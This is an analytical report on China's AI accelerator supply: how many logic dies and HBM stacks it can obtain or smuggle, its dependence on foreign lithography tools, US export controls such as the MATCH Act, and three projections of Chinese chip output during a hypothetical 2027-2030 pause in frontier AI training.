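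Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei received more than 2.9 million Ascend dies from TSMC, while Blablová and Rahman cite an estimate of over 2 million. Either supply would cover most of Huawei's Ascend sales up to the end of 2025. Based on SemiAnalysis's unit counts, the Ascends shipped in 2024 and 2025 contained almost 2 million dies, so Huawei would have needed about 2.5 million if a fifth of the packages failed (own arithmetic). With 2.9 million dies from TSMC, it could have built them all without SMIC. With 2 million, it would have needed about half a million from SMIC, which is roughly what the US Commerce Department's estimate of 200,000 chips in 2025 implies.

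Huawei's past sales are therefore poor evidence of how many dies SMIC can make. At the yield in Epoch's phone-chip example, SMIC would have to process about 207,000 wafers to get 2.9 million good 910C dies. That equals ten months of China's entire advanced output as estimated by Nikkei (own arithmetic).

Patel and colleagues expected the TSMC dies to run out by about June 2026. Huawei probably used some of those dies in the 910Cs it built that year, which would have left SMIC with more wafers for the 950.

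They also believe that Huawei still gets other chips from TSMC through shell companies, including the switches that connect its Ascend chips and a server processor made on a 5 nm process. If TSMC stopped making these, SMIC would have to use some of its advanced wafers to make them.

### Memory bought before the controls

The foreign memory came mostly from Samsung, which had struggled to sell its HBM to Western accelerator makers. Patel and colleagues put China's total at 13 million stacks, of which Samsung supplied 11.4 million directly. Samsung shipped 7 million of those between December 2, 2024, when the US announced controls, and December 31, the deadline for full compliance. Officials and the press had been signaling the restrictions for months before the announcement.

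Those 7 million stacks were enough for about 700,000 910Cs after packaging losses. Together, those chips would have more than four times the computing power of the chips Epoch expects Huawei to build with Chinese HBM in 2026 (own arithmetic).

Epoch AI assumes that Huawei got 80% of the memory stockpile, or 10.4 million stacks. It estimates that Huawei used 7.6 million of them to make about 300,000 910Bs, with four stacks each, and 610,000 910Cs, with eight each, at a packaging yield of 80%. The remaining 2.8 million stacks were enough for 280,000 more 910Cs in 2026.

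Huawei's share of the original stockpile matters a lot, because each additional 10% would have been enough for another 130,000 910Cs (own arithmetic). But even if Huawei had received all 13 million stacks, it would have had enough left for only about 540,000 chips, so a larger share would make the stockpile last only months longer.

### Smuggled memory

Nobody outside the trade knows how much HBM still reaches China. Patel and colleagues wrote that CoAsia Electronics and Faraday had supplied China with HBM attached to nonfunctional chips. In September 2025, they believed this had stopped, because the companies' revenues had returned to normal, but they thought other routes might exist.

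Epoch AI estimates the volume of smuggled memory from the same two companies' revenue. It counts revenue above a normal baseline as sales of smuggled memory, assumes a price of $15 per gigabyte, and assumes Huawei gets 80% of the memory. That would be enough for about 150,000 910Cs in 2025 and 80,000 units of the 950DT in 2026. Working backward from those chip counts gives about $450 million of smuggled memory in 2025 and $180 million in 2026 (own arithmetic).

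The estimate depends as much on the price per gigabyte as on the revenue. At $45 per gigabyte, the same money would buy enough memory for only 50,000 910Cs and 27,000 950DTs (own arithmetic). The excess revenue could also have an innocent explanation, and the method misses smugglers that don't publish accounts. Epoch calls its estimate highly speculative and says it should be treated as a scenario.

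To test how much smuggling could matter, Epoch supposes that Huawei smuggles in ten times as much HBM in 2028 as it gets from Chinese factories. Huawei's output would then rise from just under 1 million H100-equivalents to about 11 million, or 11% of Nvidia's. Epoch considers this implausible. It would require about 2.7 billion gigabytes of smuggled HBM, 13 times the whole 2024 stockpile (own arithmetic). Smuggling at the rate Epoch infers for 2025 would add less than a tenth to Huawei's domestic HBM supply in 2028.

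The test also leaves out logic dies. If the chips needed as much silicon per unit of computing power as the 950, making 11 million H100-equivalents would take about 91,000 advanced wafers a month, more than four times Nikkei's estimate of national output (own arithmetic). The supply of logic dies would also limit output if Washington lifted its controls and let Huawei buy all the HBM it wanted. Output could rise quickly at first, but only until SMIC ran out of dies.

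### The lithography machines in China

The Dutch company ASML makes most of the world's lithography machines, including nearly all of the immersion DUV scanners that SMIC needs for advanced chips. These scanners put a layer of water between the lens and the wafer to print finer patterns. SMIC's 7 nm lines use ASML's NXT:2000i-class scanners and a comparable machine from Nikon, according to *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion* in Tom's Hardware.

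Patel and colleagues wrote that in 2025 ASML could also still sell China an older lithography machine, the NXT:1980, even for some SMIC sites, and that this machine can make 7nm-class chips at lower throughput and yield. Broadband Breakfast's *Bipartisan Bill Targets China’s Access to U.S. Semiconductor Technology* (2026) reports that supporters of tighter rules also worry that Chinese companies buy machines for older factories and later move them to advanced ones.

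SMIC doesn't need many scanners for AI chips. If a scanner can expose 250 wafers an hour, runs 80% of the time, and must make 60 immersion exposures per 7nm-class wafer because of multipatterning, it can handle about 2,400 wafers a month. Nine scanners would then be enough for 20,000 wafers a month (illustrative figures and own arithmetic), though a real factory would need more because it needs spares and cannot balance its machines perfectly. A ban on new sales would still have little effect on the output of existing lines, but losing service for the installed scanners could reduce it a lot.

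### Service and spare parts

American toolmakers such as Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA are not allowed to service equipment in China's advanced factories. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*, from June 2026, explains that the Netherlands and Japan still let ASML and Tokyo Electron do so, even for machines they can no longer sell there. Both companies keep full-time staff at the factories to calibrate machines, replace parts and prevent breakdowns. Some experts think the machines would stop working within a year without this help.

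ChinaTalk doubts that the factories would stop. Most of the engineers who do the work are Chinese and live in China, so they could work for the factories or local contractors. Parts would be harder to replace. A DUV scanner regularly needs new lasers, which come from ASML's subsidiary Cymer or the Japanese company Gigaphoton. A Chinese company, RSLaser, might be able to supply a substitute, and unauthorized suppliers sell many other parts. ChinaTalk admits that nobody knows what would happen.

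SMIC has kept making 7nm-class chips under the ban on American servicing, without official help from Applied Materials, Lam or KLA. This is only partial evidence of how it would cope without other foreign servicing, because Japanese and Chinese companies make similar etching and deposition machines, but there is no proven substitute for an ASML scanner.

Output can fall even while the scanners keep running. If worse alignment and older parts raised SMIC's defect density from 0.26 to 0.40 per square centimeter, the yield of an Ascend 950 die would fall from 35% to 20%, and each wafer would produce over 40% fewer good dies (own arithmetic). SMIC might be able to hide such a decline for some time because it doesn't publish its yields.

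### Tools for high-bandwidth memory

Memory makers depend on a wider range of foreign tools, many of which they can still buy. Epoch AI lists the equipment Huawei plans to use to stack logic chips, and making HBM involves most of the same steps.

| Step | Foreign suppliers | Under export controls? |
|---|---|---|
| Etch holes for the vias | Lam Research, Tokyo Electron | Lam yes, Tokyo Electron no |
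| Line and fill the holes with metal | Applied Materials, Lam Research, Tokyo Electron | Yes |
| Grind the wafer thin | Disco, Accretech | Limited restrictions |
| Cut the wafer into dies | Disco, Panasonic and others | No |
| Glue the wafer to a carrier | SUSS MicroTec, EV Group and others | No |
| Inspect the result | KLA, Onto Innovation, Camtek | No |

Filling the vias is therefore the step most exposed to export controls, and CXMT reportedly finds it hard. Patel and colleagues are less sure that the controls are effective there. They wrote in 2025 that CXMT could still buy leading via-making equipment from Japanese suppliers. Advanced bonding machines from the Korean company Hanmi were off-limits, but CXMT could use older machines at a lower speed without much extra cost.

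CXMT also prepared for a cutoff by buying years' worth of tools in 2024, because it expected to be added to the US Entity List, a blacklist of companies that need a license to receive American technology. It was not listed then, and Patel and colleagues complained in September 2025 that it could still buy tools freely. Even so, they thought well-designed sanctions could greatly slow its conversion of ordinary memory lines to HBM.

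### Chinese lithography machines

China now makes its own immersion DUV scanners, but very few. In July 2026 the technology publication The Information reported that a state-backed company in Shanghai planned to make about five that year and 20 in 2027, for SMIC, Hua Hong and CXMT. Reuters then identified the company as Aishengna, according to The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep-ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says*. Aishengna was founded in 2023 and has absorbed teams from two earlier Chinese projects, one of them linked to Huawei's toolmaker SiCarrier. Reuters' source said Aishengna's machine needed more testing and was far from matching ASML's.

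ASML planned to deliver about 130 immersion systems in 2026 and to increase its capacity by 30% in 2027, according to the Ukrainian report *Конкурент ASML* (BIN.ua). By number of machines, Aishengna's planned production would be about 4% of ASML's in 2026 and 12% in 2027 (own arithmetic). Some critical parts for the Chinese machines still come from Japan, so a foreign cutoff could affect them too. Delays at Chinese suppliers were also holding back production.

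Even so, 25 machines could matter for AI chips. If each handled only a quarter as many wafers as the ASML scanner in the earlier example, the 25 could process about 15,000 advanced wafers a month (illustrative figures and own arithmetic). This assumes they can align repeated exposures to within a few nanometers, which nobody has shown they can do in volume production. SMIC had been testing a Chinese immersion scanner since September 2025. Using the first machines for older chips or less demanding layers would be safer and would free ASML scanners for Ascend wafers.

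China has made more progress with simpler lithography. In November 2026 the toolmaker SMEE said its dry machines, which print coarser features, had processed more than 10 million wafers in total, according to Global Times' *China's SMEE displays next-generation dry lithography platform at CIIE*. The figure is the company's own. An advanced chip has many coarse layers, so these machines can reduce SMIC's need for foreign equipment, but they cannot print the chip's finest wires.

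China is much further from making its own EUV machines. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* reports that Huawei was said to be testing a prototype that, like ASML's machines, makes light by firing lasers at drops of tin. Huawei allegedly aimed to start 5 nm production in 2026 and volume production in 2027. It was also reportedly exploring a second method that uses electron beams. But The News International's *China reaches major milestone as domestic DUV chip tools enter mass production* says China's EUV machine was still a prototype in July 2026. Huawei now looks very unlikely to meet the 2027 goal, and Epoch AI does not expect useful Chinese machines until after 2030.

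### The rules in December 2026

Until late 2026, US rules on chipmaking tools had hardly changed for two years. ChinaTalk found no substantive update between December 2024 and June 2026. SMIC, Huawei and YMTC are on the Entity List, but officials have to assess each of their subsidiaries separately, so the firms can set up new companies that officials have not yet examined.

The US government tried to close this gap in September 2025 with the Affiliates Rule, which extends the restrictions to any foreign company at least half owned by listed ones. The US suspended the rule that November in exchange for China suspending its limits on rare earth exports, according to Mondaq's *U.S.-China Trade Truce Extended Two Months*. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) keeps the rule suspended until January 10, 2027.

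The MATCH Act, a bill in Congress, would go much further. As introduced in April 2026, it would ban sales of immersion DUV scanners to anyone in China. It also names SMIC, CXMT, YMTC, Hua Hong and Huawei, and would normally deny them new equipment, spare parts and technical support. Allied countries would get 150 days to adopt equivalent rules, Tom's Hardware reports. After that, the United States would apply its own rules to foreign machines that contain American technology.

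The bill had not become law by early December 2026, but its chances had improved greatly. Congressional leaders had agreed to attach it to the annual defense bill, which has passed every year for half a century, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. They had also weakened the section on servicing, so that ASML and other toolmakers would need American permission to service restricted machines instead of being banned from doing so. The effect on China's existing factories would then depend mostly on how often the US government granted that permission.

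Two other bills in the same package concern finished chips. One would block sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, and the other would require a way to track where exported chips end up.

The Dutch government opposes the MATCH Act. The trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament on November 26 that the bill went "far, far too far" and might leave ASML unable to do business in China at all, according to *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales* (Quell, 2026). Global Times' *Dutch pushback over proposed US curbs on ASML* reports that if the bill passes, the government plans to consider countermeasures with the European Union and ask Washington not to enforce it. ASML expects China to provide about 20% of its sales in 2026, and service and upgrades bring in over a quarter of its revenue worldwide.

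### Do the controls hold output down?

Patel and colleagues think the existing controls have worked. They argue that without them, Huawei would have had enough memory to use SMIC's full supply of dies and would have increased Ascend production as planned. According to Liberal.gr's *Η Νομοθεσία MATCH μπλοκάρει τις φιλοδοξίες της Κίνας στους ημιαγωγούς*, analysts at the investment bank Bernstein said in April 2026 that the MATCH Act could freeze China's advanced capacity at its current level and make it almost impossible to maintain existing machines. They were commenting on the bill before Congress softened its servicing rules.

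The case against restrictions is that they push Chinese factories to buy Chinese tools, and every sale gives a Chinese toolmaker money and experience. ChinaTalk considers this a serious risk for etching and deposition, where Chinese machines are already at or near the level needed for advanced chips, though they might be slower and Chinese companies might struggle to make enough of them quickly.

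Both arguments are partly right, but for different machines. Where Chinese tools are nearly good enough, a ban mainly moves orders from foreign to Chinese companies. In lithography, where China plans to make 20 scanners in 2027, a ban would probably reduce its chip output for years. Controls may also not make China switch to its own tools much faster, since Beijing already wanted self-sufficiency.

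Poor timing has weakened the controls more clearly than substitution has. Samsung's shipments in December 2024 are the best example. Patel and colleagues say that poor timing also weakens the controls on machines, because Japan and the Netherlands often match new American rules six months late or never. In the meantime, Chinese companies place rush orders for years' worth of equipment. The MATCH Act would give them another chance to do so, though there is little sign yet of a rush at ASML. China's share of ASML's business was lower in 2026 than in 2025, according to BIN.ua.

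If a freeze of the kind Bernstein described kept CXMT and XMC from adding HBM capacity after the end of 2026, but their yields improved as Epoch expects, Huawei would have about half as much Chinese HBM for its 2028 chips as Epoch forecasts. That would still be enough for roughly 500,000 H100-equivalents, instead of 1 million (own arithmetic). CXMT's stockpile of tools makes an immediate freeze unlikely, so the loss in 2028 would probably be smaller.

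CSIS argues that export controls should be judged over a longer period. In the near term, China can build clusters as large as current American ones by combining smuggled chips, weaker chips that Nvidia made for the Chinese market and chips it makes itself. Those sources will no longer be enough if a single training run needs millions of chips by 2030. This argument assumes that the best American clusters keep growing, so it would be much weaker if AI development paused outside China.

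### How long a change takes to reach chip output

Changes in foreign supply affect output at very different speeds. A packaging firm can use imported HBM almost as soon as it arrives, because the logic dies may already be in storage. A chipmaker must first install and test a new scanner, which can take many months for an unfamiliar model, and the first wafers then take about five months to become finished accelerators.

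The delays below are rough estimates that assume a factory with space ready needs six to twelve months to install and approve a new scanner.

| Change | Likely delay before output changes (own estimate) |
|---|---|
| Foreign HBM stops or becomes available again | A few months, or longer if there is a stockpile |
| Foreign companies stop servicing scanners | About five months at the earliest; up to 17 months if machines last a year |
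| Foreign companies stop selling scanners | 11 to 17 months after the last delivery, plus the time it takes to install any machines in storage |
| SMIC receives its first Chinese scanners in late 2026 | Late 2027 at the earliest |

If the MATCH Act became law at the end of December 2026 with its 150-day deadline intact, the United States could impose the new controls on foreign companies from about the end of May 2027. A ban on new scanners would begin to slow the growth of accelerator output between roughly May and November 2028 (own arithmetic), or later if SMIC had machines in storage. Barring ASML from servicing its machines could reduce output as early as the fall of 2027.

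## How many chips China could add during a multi-year pause

In the middle of three cases, China would add chips equal to almost 10 million H100s during an illustrative pause in which other countries stopped training frontier models from January 2027 to December 2030. That is less than half of what Epoch AI expects from Nvidia in 2026 alone, but about 50 times the number needed to repeat the largest training run that Epoch had estimated by September 2025. The three cases extend existing production forecasts, because nobody seems to have published an estimate of how many AI chips China would make during such a pause. The closest work, ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, measures the American lead in months instead of chips.

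### Three cases for 2027 to 2030

The low case counts only chips with Chinese HBM. It uses Epoch AI's median forecast for 2028. For 2027, it assumes that the usable memory from each wafer is halfway between Epoch's implied figures for 2026 and 2028. It also assumes that half of that year's memory goes into 96-gigabyte Ascend 950DTs and half into 960DTs. After 2028, it assumes that HBM capacity and yields stop growing, as they might if China couldn't get more tools.

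In the middle case, HBM capacity grows by 45,000 wafers per month every year after 2028, the same increase SemiAnalysis expects in 2028. China also keeps making other chips at the 2026 rate. Each year it makes 750,000 950PRs, which probably use no HBM, and 100,000 chips with smuggled HBM. The first number is Huawei's plan for 2026, and the second is Epoch's estimate for Huawei scaled up to all designers.

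The high case is the same until the end of 2028. HBM capacity then rises steeply to 600,000 wafers a month at the end of 2030. Epoch's figure of 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents for Huawei that year is based on the same assumption. Chinese companies put the memory into chips like the Ascend 970 in 2029 and the 980 in 2030.

All three cases cover every Chinese chip designer. The estimates start from the national supply of HBM, because the companies all want the same wafers from CXMT and adding up their production plans would count some memory twice. Huawei gets roughly 70% of that supply, and the estimates assume that other designers get as much computing power from each gigabyte of HBM as Huawei does.

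| Chips finished in | Low: units | Low: H100-equivalents | Middle: units | Middle: H100-equivalents | High: units | High: H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 1.1 million | 0.7 million | 2.0 million | 1.1 million | 2.0 million | 1.1 million |
| 2028 | 1.4 million | 1.4 million | 2.2 million | 1.8 million | 2.2 million | 1.8 million |
| 2029 | 2.2 million | 2.2 million | 3.2 million | 2.8 million | 3.9 million | 6.0 million |
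| 2030 | 2.3 million | 2.3 million | 4.2 million | 3.8 million | 6.7 million | 22 million |
| Total | 6.9 million | 6.6 million | 11.6 million | 9.6 million | 14.8 million | 31 million |

All of these figures are this report's own calculations, and the totals use unrounded numbers. Huawei alone would account for 4.5 million H100-equivalents in the low case, 7.1 million in the middle case and about 21 million in the high case.

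We calculate that, in the low case, four years of Chinese production would equal 29% of the 23 million H100-equivalents expected from Nvidia for 2026. The share would be 42% in the middle case and 134% in the high case.

The length of the pause matters more than which case is used. If the pause ended after two years, China would have added between 2.1 and 2.9 million H100-equivalents. After three years, it would have added 5.8 million in the middle case and 9 million in the high case (own arithmetic). Over 70% of the high case's total comes in 2030, and that year's production depends on factories that don't exist yet and a chip that Huawei has described only in outline.

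The high case also needs more advanced logic wafers than China reportedly aims to produce. At the defect density in Epoch's phone-chip example, making all the accelerators in the 2030 row would take about 150,000 wafers a month (own arithmetic), compared with China's reported target of 100,000. If China met that target and used every wafer for accelerators, it could make about 14 million H100-equivalents in 2030, and the four-year total would fall to about 23 million. The middle case would need about 32,000 wafers a month in 2030, or 40,000 with Huawei's phone processors. The larger figure is twice Nikkei's estimate for early 2026, but less than the capacity SemiAnalysis thinks SMIC already has.

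Low memory yields could reduce all three totals. The cases assume that about 41% of CXMT's HBM dies end up in working stacks by 2028. Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard* says that only a fifth of CXMT's HBM3 was usable in late 2026. If the yield reached only 30% by 2028 and output in the other years fell in proportion, the low total would be about 4.8 million H100-equivalents and the middle total about 7.5 million (own arithmetic).

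The table leaves out other designers' chips with ordinary memory. DIGITIMES's forecast for 2026 implies that these companies could make roughly half a million more chips than their share of CXMT's HBM could support. Many of those extra chips probably use foreign memory bought earlier. If the companies could make that many a year with Chinese memory, and each chip equaled a 950PR, they would add another million H100-equivalents in four years (own arithmetic).

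The middle case seems the best guide for the first two years. Its figures for 2029 and 2030 depend on a guess that CXMT will keep expanding at a steady pace, and the true figures could easily be half or double those estimates.

### A pause on training or on chip production

If other countries stop only the training of new frontier models, their companies can keep buying chips to run existing ones. Nvidia's sales might still fall, because training uses a lot of chips. At the 2026 rate, Nvidia would add 92 million H100-equivalents in four years, almost ten times the Chinese total in the middle case (own arithmetic). Epoch forecasts nearly 100 million in 2028 alone if there is no pause.

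Chinese labs could still train the best model during such a pause, because the countries that had paused would be using their chips for other work. But those countries could resume training at any time with far more computing power than China, and their lead in chips would probably have grown during the pause. They would need time to restart their research, and some of their engineers might have left.

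If a pause also stopped the production of AI chips, other countries would have only the chips they owned at the end of 2026, minus those that wore out. Even then, Nvidia's 2026 output alone would exceed everything China added in the middle case. But China would gain on the rest of the world every year, and in the high case its additions would exceed Nvidia's 2026 output during 2030.

A production cap would also leave foreign factories with spare capacity. Korean memory makers, for example, could lose their main customers for HBM while Chinese buyers were still willing to pay several times the normal price. Until about 2028, memory limits how many of its better chips China can make more than logic does, so a cap that didn't cover HBM could lead to smuggling that increases Chinese output.

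### How many chips one training run needs

A country can be far behind in total computing power and still have enough for one very large training run. The number of H100-equivalents that a run needs is:

*operations ÷ (operations per second per chip × share of peak speed used × seconds)*

The largest training run for which Epoch AI had published an estimate by September 2025 used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. If a lab gets 35% of the H100's peak 16-bit speed and trains for 90 days, it needs:

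*5 × 10²⁶ ÷ (989 × 10¹² × 0.35 × 7.78 × 10⁶) ≈ 186,000*

That is about 190,000 H100-equivalents, or 370,000 Ascend 950DTs (own arithmetic). A cluster of Ascends would probably be less efficient than this assumes, but a lab with no foreign competitor could spend longer on the run. The table shows both effects, along with a run ten times as large.

| Run | 90 days at 35% | 90 days at 20% | 365 days at 20% |
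|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10²⁶ operations | 186,000 | 325,000 | 80,000 |
| 5 × 10²⁷ operations | 1.9 million | 3.3 million | 800,000 |

The figures are our own calculations, in H100-equivalents. Even in the low case, China's 2027 output would be enough for the smaller run in every column. The larger run at 35% would need most of China's 2027 and 2028 output in the low case, or its output from 2027 to about mid-2028 in the middle case. A year-long run at 20% would need only slightly more chips than China adds in 2027 in the low case.

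China may already have enough chips for the smaller run. RAND estimated that the Ascend dies Huawei got from TSMC were equivalent to about 1 million H100s. Epoch's median estimates of Huawei's total output from 2024 to 2026 add up to 1.6 million H100-equivalents (own arithmetic), although these chips are spread across many owners and include older 910Bs. The obstacles to a run of this size are getting the chips into one place and making them work together.

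CSIS similarly argues that China needs only a critical mass of AI chips, just as a country with a nuclear deterrent doesn't need as many warheads as its rival. It thought China might keep pace with the leading American clusters up to a size of 300,000 to 500,000 GPUs. If those GPUs were H100s, Chinese factories in the middle case would make enough chips to match 500,000 of them in about half a year in 2027 (own arithmetic).

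Nobody outside the companies knows how much compute was used to train the best closed models of 2026, and there are no published estimates to replace the 2025 figure. If one of those models took 5 × 10²⁷ operations, China could not match it in a 90-day training run until 2028. If it took 10²⁸, China would need 3.7 million H100-equivalents at 35% utilization, which it would reach in early 2029 in the middle case (own arithmetic).

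A lab also needs computing power beyond the final run, because it first has to test many ideas on smaller models and some large runs fail. *2028* (2026), a policy paper from the American AI company Anthropic, argues that better algorithms can't replace computing power because finding them takes experiments that also need chips. According to eWeek's *China’s AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US*, Lin Junyang, then technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, said that American labs had 10 to 100 times as much computing power as Chinese ones, which let them train larger and more experimental models.

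If China has enough chips for one large training run, it can match a known kind of model. But it may have far too few for the research needed to go beyond that, especially if the same chips also have to serve hundreds of millions of users.

### Pooling chips in one project

The Chinese government could make larger training runs possible without producing more chips, by pooling the chips developers already have. Blablová and Rahman judged that China's domestic chips in 2025 were spread among too many developers for training at the largest scales. In a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, China has 15% of the world's AI computing power in 2027 and puts two-thirds of it into one national project. The leading American company has 15% to 20% of the world total, so the national project is fairly close to it in size, even though the United States as a whole has five times as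 much computing power as China.

The group regards such fast pooling as an assumption in China's favor. But a pause elsewhere would give Beijing a stronger reason to try it, because a single national project could then take the lead. If that project received two-thirds of the middle case's output from 2027 and 2028, it would have almost 2 million H100-equivalents (own arithmetic), enough to perform 5 × 10²⁷ operations in a 90-day run at 35% utilization.

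The chips would be hard to put in one place. At 200,000 960DTs per site, the cluster size that Huawei's Liao Heng considers conservative, the larger run would need about nine sites (own arithmetic), which would have to exchange data over long distances. Pooling would also take chips from companies that need them to earn money. Hindustan Times reports that DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Z.ai are unprofitable and have to keep releasing new models to raise funds, so a national project might put some of them out of business.

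### Moving wafers from phones to AI

During a pause, the state could also tell SMIC to make accelerators instead of phone processors. If SMIC used all of Huawei's phone wafers for Ascend 950s, middle-case output in 2028 would rise from 1.8 million to 2.8 million H100-equivalents (own arithmetic).

HBM would already be fully used, so most of the extra chips would have to be 950PRs or similar chips, which are poorly suited to reinforcement learning. Huawei would also lose most of its phone business, so the extra chips are more likely in an open race than in a pause that Beijing sees as temporary.

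Beijing could also order CXMT to move wafers from ordinary memory to HBM. But this would take extra machines, some of which are exposed to foreign export controls, and a pause would probably tighten those controls.

### Tighter controls during a pause

Some of the people who want to slow AI down also want to restrict China's chip supply further. In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposes that democracies coordinate to limit the rate of AI progress and then seek an agreement with authoritarian governments. He also asks Washington to stop selling China powerful chips and chipmaking equipment, and to crack down on smuggling and remote access to foreign data centers, according to Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*. As the headline suggests, the Chinese government criticized the plan rather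 than agreeing to slow down too.

If new controls froze China's HBM capacity at the level expected for the end of 2026, but yields still improved, the low case would fall from 6.6 million H100-equivalents to about 2.7 million over four years (own arithmetic). Such an early freeze is unlikely, but even this lower output would be enough for the larger training run by late 2029 if one project had all the chips. Controls can delay China from reaching that threshold by about a year, but probably can't prevent it during a four-year pause.

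Tighter controls would also increase demand for Chinese chips. Executives at Tencent and Alibaba expect Chinese labs to rely more on domestic chips, according to The Straits Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs*. But the factories already sell everything they can make, so more demand would do little to raise output in the short run.

### Idle foreign chips

Foreign chips could reach China faster than any factory could make new ones. During a training pause, some of these chips would be used less, and their owners would want to rent them out or sell them. If Chinese labs used 5% of Nvidia's 2026 output, they would gain 1.15 million H100-equivalents, slightly more than all Chinese production in 2027 in the middle case (own arithmetic).

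China already depends heavily on these routes. Remote access to foreign data centers provides nearly a quarter of its AI computing power and smuggled chips another fifth, according to estimates from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, reported by Hindustan Times. The institute also estimated that the United States would add 31 times as much computing power as China in 2026 without smuggling, but only 10 times as much if smuggling continued at its usual rate. At that rate, smuggled chips would add about twice as much as all of China's other sources combined (own arithmetic).

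The two routes would respond differently to a pause. If the pausing countries banned large training runs in their own data centers, and someone checked what the chips were doing, Chinese labs training there would lose that computing power on the first day. Part of this loss may come without a pause, because Washington announced in November 2026 that data centers would need a license to rent computing power above a certain threshold to Chinese clients. Hindustan Times reports that Tencent's president, Martin Lau, has already said that training of its Hunyuan models will slow. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) warns that Chinese models may fall up to nine months behind.

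Smuggling, by contrast, would become easier, because unneeded chips would be cheaper and their owners might vet buyers less carefully. Many of Nvidia's H200s are reportedly already in Hong Kong, and Beijing could let them into the mainland if it stopped protecting Chinese chipmakers from competition. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that 3 million H200s would give China more computing power than it could make at home until at least 2028 or 2029. The H200 has the same peak arithmetic speed as the H100, so 3 million of them would equal the middle case's whole output for 2027 and 2028 (own arithmetic).

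In a pause of one or two years, keeping track of existing foreign chips would limit China more than slowing its factories would, though the factories matter more in a longer pause.

### From a wafer to a working cluster

The chips in the table are finished but not yet running. After the five months from wafer to chip, companies still have to build the servers, ship them, connect them and find the faulty ones. If that takes three months (own assumption), the whole process takes eight. Even if SMIC started extra wafers on the first day of a pause in January 2027, the chips would not join a cluster until about September.

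New factories would take much longer. Even if built as quickly as Hua Hong's Wuxi plant, an advanced factory funded in January 2027 would produce its first chips around the end of 2028, and only in small numbers. A two-year pause would end before factories started in response could noticeably increase China's chip output.

The delay also reduces what China could use by December 2030. In the middle case, about a million H100-equivalents would be finished but still waiting for installation when the pause ended. In the high case, the number would be almost 7 million, because output would be growing so fast (own arithmetic). To finish a 90-day run before the pause ended, a lab would need its chips installed by the beginning of October 2030, so SMIC and CXMT would have to start the wafers by about February.

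### How long a lead would last

Published arguments about slowing down are mostly about how many months of its lead the United States could give up. According to Qian in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Amodei writes that pacing among democracies can go only as far as their lead over China allows. In an earlier interview with ChinaTalk, he gave the example of a two-year lead, six months of which the United States could spend making its systems safe. In his essay, he hopes for an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability and says that pacing doesn't mean halting training, so a complete four-year stop goes far beyond what he describes.

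Estimates of the American lead are also shorter than four years. ChinaTalk puts Chinese models about seven months behind by public release date, and thinks the true gap is around two months longer because American labs hold back their best models. The gap is this small partly because of distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a better one. The Institute for Progress estimates that the top American labs have about 16 times as much computing power as the top Chinese labs. Based on how capabilities have grown with computing power in the past, that should give the American labs a lead of about 13 months, but distillation closes about half of that gap.

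Anthropic thinks the United States could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028 if it closed the gaps in its export controls and stopped distillation. Anthropic competes with Chinese labs, so it would benefit commercially from both measures. Its figures for Huawei's output relative to Nvidia's match those from the Council on Foreign Relations, so they add no independent support.

A four-year pause would outlast any of these leads if China kept improving at its present speed. But China might slow down, because it would have no new American models to learn from. ChinaTalk argues that if American labs held new models back for six months, Chinese labs would lose about six months of material to copy, and the gap might hardly change. It concludes that the United States could regulate on its own without necessarily losing its lead. But its analysis covers limits on computing power and release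 delays, under which American labs keep making progress. During a complete stop they would make none, and China could pass them even if it improved slowly.

If the institute's estimate is right, the top Chinese labs would need about 16 times their current computing power to match the top American labs. In the middle case, the total computing power of all Ascends made since 2024 would rise from 1.6 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026 to 8.7 million at the end of 2030, about 5.5 times as much (own arithmetic). New production alone would leave China's labs well short. A national project that combined the chips of three equally large labs could make up the remaining factor of three. Better algorithms would lower the requirement further, while losing rented foreign chips would raise it.

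Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, by the blogger Scott Alexander, uses the chip gap to defend measures much milder than a pause. He estimates that America has about ten times China's computing power, a lead of one or two years, and that proposed safety laws would add only 1% to 2% to the cost of training. An American lab could then train a model about 9.8 times as large as China's best instead of 10 times. His argument is convincing for laws that add so little cost, but it doesn't extend to a complete stop. He also points out that most people who want a pause want China to join it under an enforceable treaty.

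Alexander expects China to solve its chip shortage sometime in the 2030s, and thinks American regulation could then carry a real risk of losing the lead. The AI Futures Project thinks China may make significant numbers of its own chips in the early 2030s if export controls stay as weak as they have been, or in the late 2030s if the United States enforces them strictly and extends them to key equipment and components. The middle case, almost 4 million H100-equivalents a year by 2030, fits the earlier date. That would be a few percent of Nvidia's output if Nvidia were still growing. After four years without new foreign chips, China would be adding about a sixth of Nvidia's 2026 output every year.
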